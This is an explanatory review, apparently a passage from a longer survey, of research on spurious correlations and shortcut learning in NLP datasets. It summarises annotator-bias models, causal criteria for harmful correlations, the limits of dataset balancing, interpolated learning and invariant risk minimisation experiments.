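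2. Understanding language therefore means combining many pieces, each of which reveals little about the label on its own.
3. A model that predicts the label from one word has learned something else, such as how often reviewers use "amazing" or what habits the annotators had.
4. A dataset for language understanding should therefore make all labels equally likely given any single word.

"Competency Problems: On Finding and Removing Artifacts in Language Data" defines a *competency problem* as a task in which no word, taken alone, gives information about the label. With two labels, this means p(y | word) = 0.5 for every word.

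The argument depends on what the dataset is for. Gardner and colleagues accept that "amazing" is useful to a system that only has to classify reviews accurately, but they want the condition to hold in data that test whether a machine understands how language expresses sentiment. Their reasoning also has a gap, because context can reverse a word's contribution without doing so in half of all texts.

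They explain the correlations in real datasets with a simple model of annotators. A person draws an example from a distribution that meets the condition. If the example combines a particular word with label 0, the person rejects it with probability r and draws again. Half of the examples with the word have label 1, and the person keeps all of these. The other half have label 0, and the person keeps a share 1 − r of them. In the finished dataset,

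p(label 1 | word) = 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5(1 − r)) = 1 / (2 − r)

A rejection rate of 20% raises this probability from 50% to 56%, and a rate of 90% raises it to 91%. Collecting more examples in the same way leaves the bias unchanged but makes it easier to detect. Gardner and colleagues tested all 28,000 words in SNLI for a statistically significant link with a label, and very many had one. At their significance level, a word that appears 100 times has a significant link if about 57% of its appearances come with the same label. For a word that appears 10,000 times, about 36% is enough, compared with 33% by chance.

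Rejecting examples changes how often each text appears but not its correct label, so Gardner and colleagues classify the bias as a covariate shift. If the full text determines the label, the Bayes-optimal predictor for the biased data doesn't need single-word correlations, so the bias alone can't explain why a model relies on them.

They also suggest a reason that concerns the learner. Texts vary so much that a dataset rarely contains two that differ in only one word, so it provides little evidence of how changing one word affects the label. Many rules therefore fit the data, and a learner that prefers simple rules may choose one whose output rarely changes when a single word changes, even if the true rule is more sensitive.

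Their experiments used two small language models that had been *pretrained* on a large amount of general text and that others had then *fine-tuned*, or trained further on a specific task. They gave each model a single word as the first sentence and left the second sentence empty. For ALBERT-base, fine-tuned on SNLI, the words most strongly linked with a label raised its predicted probability by 8 to 15 percentage points compared with the least linked words. For RoBERTa-base, fine-tuned on an inference dataset about a hundredth the size of SNLI, the difference was 2 points. However, even an ideal predictor might follow the correlation when given only one word. The test shows that the models had learned the correlation, but not how much they use it in full sentences.

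### Predicting the label and affecting it

Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies that a word can predict the label without affecting it, or affect it without predicting it. In his toy example, each sentence has a subject ("the pizza"), a linking verb ("turned out to be") and an adjective ("delicious"). The sentiment depends only on the verb and the adjective.

Suppose that half of the sentences are about pizza and half about sushi, and that the writers tend to prefer pizza. A number α between −1 and 1 sets the strength of this preference:

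p(positive | pizza) = (1 + α) / 2

With α = 0.6, 80% of the sentences about pizza are positive, but replacing "pizza" with "sushi" never changes a sentence's sentiment. The subject predicts the sentiment but doesn't affect it, so a model that relies on the subject will fail on sentences by people who prefer sushi.

Now suppose half of the positive sentences and half of the negative ones contain a negated verb, such as "wasn't". Positive sentences then contain "was delicious" and "wasn't disappointing" equally often, and negative ones contain "was disappointing" and "wasn't delicious" equally often. No verb or adjective predicts the sentiment on its own, yet changing either one reverses it. This is the XOR structure that LaBonte and Muthukumar studied.

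This balance is unlikely in real text because it requires negated sentences to be as common as plain ones. If 10% of positive and 10% of negative sentences contain a negation, "delicious" indicates a positive sentence 90% of the time. That correlation violates Gardner and colleagues' condition, even though annotator bias didn't cause it.

Eisenstein concludes that developers need knowledge of the task to decide which correlations are harmful. A word's correlation with the label may be harmful, but it takes a causal argument to show that it is. He doubts that anyone can write a complete causal model of language, but partial knowledge may be enough, such as knowing that the names of the actors in a film should not affect whether a review of it is positive.

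### The word "not"

Negation is harder to classify as a shortcut than an actor's name because it changes the meaning of a sentence. *Analyzing machine-learned representations* (2019) reports that 58.4% of the SNLI examples with a negation are contradictions, compared with 33.3% by chance. *Causal Inference in Natural Language Processing* (2021) notes that this correlation appears in crowdsourced data but not in text produced under more natural conditions. If the test for a shortcut is whether the correlation disappears in more natural text, "not" is a shortcut.

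Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, describe such features with two probabilities from the theory of causation:

- The *probability of necessity* is the chance that an example's label would change if something else replaced the feature.
- The *probability of sufficiency* is the chance that adding the feature to an example with a different label would produce the label in question.

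A director's name in a film review has a low probability of necessity and a low probability of sufficiency. The word "not" can have a high probability of necessity for contradiction, but its probability of sufficiency is low.

In one of their examples, the hypothesis "The differential will not grow" contradicts the premise "The differential compounds to a hefty sum over time". Without "not", the hypothesis would follow from the premise, so the word is necessary for the label. But it is not sufficient for a contradiction, because the same hypothesis would be an entailment if the premise were "The differential will stay the same".

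A model that labels every hypothesis containing "not" as a contradiction would get the second example wrong. A model that ignores "not" would do no better overall, because it would give the same answer for "will grow" and "will not grow", and at least one of those answers would be wrong. The stable feature is the meaning of the premise and hypothesis together, which includes "not". The model should learn to combine the word correctly with its context.

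Joshi and colleagues give two reasons why a model might rely too much on "not". The word may correlate with the label in the training data because of how people wrote the examples. Or the model may fail to learn how the word interacts with others, as in a double negation, even when the data contain no such correlation. Rebalancing the data addresses the correlation directly but doesn't guarantee that the model will learn the interaction.

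Eisenstein adds that neither his causal criterion nor Gardner and colleagues' condition gives a reason to treat a negation such as "not" differently from an adjective such as "delicious". Both words affect the label and both may correlate with it, so treating only the correlation with "not" as a fault requires a further argument.

### The limits of balancing

Schwartz and Stanovsky (2022), in *On the Limitations of Dataset Balancing*, show that balancing single words can leave other shortcuts in place. Their toy training set has four examples:

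| Text | Sentiment |
|---|---|
| very good | Positive |
| very bad | Negative |
| not good | Negative |
| not bad | Positive |

Every word appears once with each label, so no single word predicts the sentiment. But a model can memorise the four pairs, and it would then classify "not very good" as positive because that phrase contains "very good".

A developer could balance pairs of words too, then longer combinations. But balancing every combination up to the length of the longest text would leave no information for predicting the label. Schwartz and Stanovsky leave open whether some intermediate level of balancing would remove all the shortcuts and keep enough of the useful information.

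They also argue that full balancing is undesirable, because texts often leave out information that readers fill in from general knowledge. For example, people are usually happy to receive a gift, so a reader can reasonably assume that a recipient is happy unless the text indicates otherwise. In the terms used for Colored MNIST, the stable feature is incomplete, and the best predictor uses the correlation.

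Such defaults can also make a model overconfident. Schwartz and Stanovsky gave a RoBERTa-large sentiment classifier a sentence saying that, to the writer's "great surprise", a film wasn't what they had expected. It's unclear from the sentence whether the surprise was pleasant, but the model classified it as positive with 99.99% confidence. Schwartz and Stanovsky suggest letting models abstain in such cases, and acknowledge that one sentence can't show how common the problem is.

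Removing or editing examples can fail for more practical reasons. Gururangan and colleagues point out that deleting every contradiction that contains "no" would make "no" a sign of the other two labels. Gardner and colleagues studied edits in which people changed a text slightly and then relabelled it. Under strong independence assumptions, such edits remove a bias only if they change the label about half the time. In a set of yes-or-no questions, the edits changed the label at a median rate of 43% across words, and almost all the single-word correlations disappeared from the edited texts. In film reviews, the edits always changed the label, and the correlations were about as common as before.

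Joshi and colleagues used RoBERTa-large and MultiNLI to test what a model learns from balanced data. They examined an irrelevant feature, two exclamation marks that they added to some hypotheses, and a feature that is often necessary for entailment, the share of the hypothesis's words that also appear in the premise. For each feature, they balanced the labels within each group of examples, trained the model on one group and tested it on the other.

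For the exclamation marks, accuracy was similar on both groups. For word overlap, models trained on high-overlap examples did poorly on low-overlap ones, especially entailments, even though overlap was uncorrelated with the label in training. Joshi and colleagues explain this by the different knowledge each group requires. A high-overlap entailment may depend on a synonym, while a low-overlap one may depend on a fact, such as northern Canada being cold. But their models had seen no low-overlap examples, and a balanced dataset with both groups would be an easier test. The result therefore shows that balancing a dataset doesn't make up for a lack of variety in it.

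They also tried to remove the overlap information from the model's internal representations. Accuracy on the hardest group fell sharply once most of that information was gone, while removing the information about exclamation marks had little effect. This supports their claim that a model should not become insensitive to a necessary feature.

### What pretraining changes

Pretraining could make the stable feature easier to learn from a small dataset, as Marty and colleagues suggested in their description-length theory, but it could also introduce shortcuts from the general text. Schwartz and Stanovsky propose avoiding large task-specific datasets by giving a pretrained model a few examples, or none. If this doesn't change the model's parameters, the model has little opportunity to learn the annotators' habits. They warn that the model may still have learned spurious correlations in pretraining,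 and they don't test the proposal experimentally.

Joshi and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base and RoBERTa-large on MultiNLI and tested them on HANS, a set of inference examples in which every word of the hypothesis also appears in the premise. When the premise did not entail the hypothesis, BERT-base was right 12.9% of the time and RoBERTa-large 56.2%. Both were fine-tuned on the same data, with the same annotator bias, so the difference must come from the models, although these differ in size as well as in pretraining.

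Measured shortcut learning also depends heavily on the test. On high-overlap MultiNLI examples where the hypothesis did not follow from the premise, the same two models were right 82.5% and 93.6% of the time. HANS uses constructions that are rare in MultiNLI, such as certain passive sentences, so a low score on HANS may reflect unfamiliar grammar as well as reliance on word overlap.

### Interpolated learning

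Korakakis, Vlachos and Weller (2025), in *Mitigating Shortcut Learning with InterpoLated Learning*, kept the training data fixed and changed the training procedure. They first train a small auxiliary model and treat the examples it misclassifies as the minority group. Whenever the main model trains on a majority example, the method mixes in a random minority example with the same label:

representation = (1 − λ) · majority example + λ · minority example

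The mixing weight λ is a random number between 0 and 0.5, so the majority example always contributes at least half. The label stays the same, and minority examples remain unmixed.

The main experiments fine-tuned BERT-base. The table compares the method with standard training, both on ordinary test data and on data where the shortcut often fails. The first three tasks are natural language inference, checking claims against evidence, and detecting duplicate questions. For CivilComments, the last column gives accuracy on the minority group.

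| Dataset | Ordinary data: standard | Interpolated | Shortcut often fails: standard | Interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 84.9% | 84.6% | 62.4% | 75.6% |
| FEVER | 88.4% | 87.8% | 55.9% | 68.7% |
| QQP | 90.2% | 89.8% | 33.8% | 56.9% |
| CivilComments | 85.2% | 84.7% | 63.5% | 73.9% |

Averaged over five runs, the improvements are large, and accuracy on ordinary data hardly changed. Training on the same examples can therefore produce models that rely on a shortcut to very different degrees. Standard training fit the minority examples only towards the end, which agrees with the evidence that networks learn the stable feature late.

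However, the procedure works partly through the data. Korakakis and colleagues describe it as implicit data augmentation because it makes minority features more common in the classifier's input. Part of its benefit may come from mixing in general. Mixup, an older method that combines random pairs of examples, raised accuracy on HANS from 62.4% to 69.3%, about half of the procedure's full improvement. The choice of examples still matters, because accuracy on the minority examples fell when Korakakis and colleagues reversed the procedure and mixed majority features into minority examples.

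The method hardly removed the word-overlap shortcut from the model's representations. A measure of how easily another model could extract word overlap went from 2.9 to 2.7, with a standard deviation of 0.3 for each. If Joshi and colleagues are right that models need word overlap, keeping it in the representations is not a defect.

When Korakakis and colleagues mislabeled 5% of the training examples, the accuracy of standard training on ordinary MultiNLI data fell from 84.9% to 41.8%. Such a small error rate would not normally reduce accuracy so much, so their comparison under label noise needs to be replicated.

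They also fine-tuned larger models, with these results on HANS:

| Model | Approximate parameters | Standard training | Interpolated learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-medium | 350 million | 61.2% | 67.8% |
| ELECTRA-large | 340 million | 76.2% | 81.8% |
| GPT2-large | 750 million | 70.8% | 77.4% |
| T5-large | 770 million | 77.8% | 82.9% |
| T5-3B | 3 billion | 78.9% | 84.5% |

GPT2-medium and ELECTRA-large are about the same size, but their results after standard training differed by 15 points, so their architecture or pretraining must matter. The training procedure also affected every model's results. But even T5-3B is far smaller than the leading language models of 2026, and all of these models were fine-tuned, so the results may not apply to large models that people use through prompts.

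### Invariance with a fixed language model

In *Disentangling Spurious Correlations*, Grunenwald, Crabbé and colleagues (2026) varied the data and the training objective separately. They froze the parameters of DistilBERT, a small pretrained model, and trained only a linear classifier on top of it, using either ERM or invariant risk minimisation (IRM), which penalises features whose relation to the label differs between training environments.

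They created shortcuts in three ways. In the first, they inserted a word that depended on the label, as colour does in Colored MNIST, and 20% of the labels were wrong. In the second, the label and the shortcut shared a confounder. In the third, they selected examples so that a feature of the text usually agreed with the label. The shortcut's strength differed between the two training environments, and its relation to the label was reversed in the test data. The tasks were to predict whether readers found a book review helpful, what topic a news article covered, and whether a film was a thriller or a romance. Each cell gives test accuracy for ERM, then IRM.

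| Source of the shortcut | Book reviews | News articles | Film descriptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label | 11.7% / 67.2% | 41.7% / 79.8% | 14.7% / 72.8% |
| Confounder | 50.1% / 63.8% | 24.4% / 69.9% | 62.2% / 69.1% |
| Selection | 54.4% / 72.1% | 75.6% / 83.6% | 20.9% / 70.1% |

IRM did better in all nine cases. Both methods trained the same classifier on the same examples, so the difference must come from the objective. ERM's objective rewards accuracy on data like the training data, and on such data ERM was more accurate in all nine cases, by 2.2 to 11.7 points. When the shortcut depended on the label, the shortcut was right 80% of the time across the two environments, while IRM's accuracy on such data was 76% to 79%. The shortcut was probably the linear classifier's best single predictor.

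Grunenwald and colleagues then changed one property of the data at a time. As they made more of the labels wrong, the text predicted the labels less well. ERM relied more on the shortcut and its test accuracy fell, while IRM's test accuracy changed little. When they widened the difference between the two environments but kept the shortcut's average strength the same, IRM's test accuracy tended to rise. Because the average strength stayed the same, this result shows that the difference itself can help IRM. Zheng and Teng's experiments on Colored MNIST lacked this control.

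Another experiment used real biographies, with the person's profession as the label and gender as the shortcut. Gender matched the typical gender of the profession in 99% of the biographies in one training environment and 80% in the other, and the test data reversed the pattern. For five pairs of similar professions, such as physician and nurse, average test accuracy was 28.3% with ERM and 72.3% with IRM. For five pairs of very different professions, such as rapper and nurse, it was 58.4% with ERM and 85.3% with IRM. The gender correlation was equally strong for every pair. The higher accuracy on very different professions fits the idea that a model relies less on a shortcut when its pretrained representations already separate the classes well, although the pairs may differ in other ways too.

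In the last experiment, Grunenwald and colleagues tested names that already had associations from pretraining. They inserted "Morgan Freeman" mostly into positive film reviews and "Adam Sandler" mostly into negative ones, in 5% of the training examples. With ERM, accuracy was 75.9% on unchanged reviews, 87.0% when they added the name that matched the sentiment, and 57.4% when they added the other one. A strong IRM penalty narrowed the range to between 67.1% and 72.6%, but lowered accuracy on unchanged reviews to 71.6%.

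The names may have been easy to learn as shortcuts because the pretrained model already linked them with good or bad films. But the training reviews contained the same correlation, so the experiment can't separate the effect of pretraining from that of the reviews. Reversing the correlation in the training reviews would help separate them, because the model should learn the reversed correlation less readily if pretraining contributed.

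All these results come from a linear classifier on a small, fixed model. Full fine-tuning could weaken IRM's advantage if it lets the model fit every training example, as happened in Wald and colleagues' simulations.
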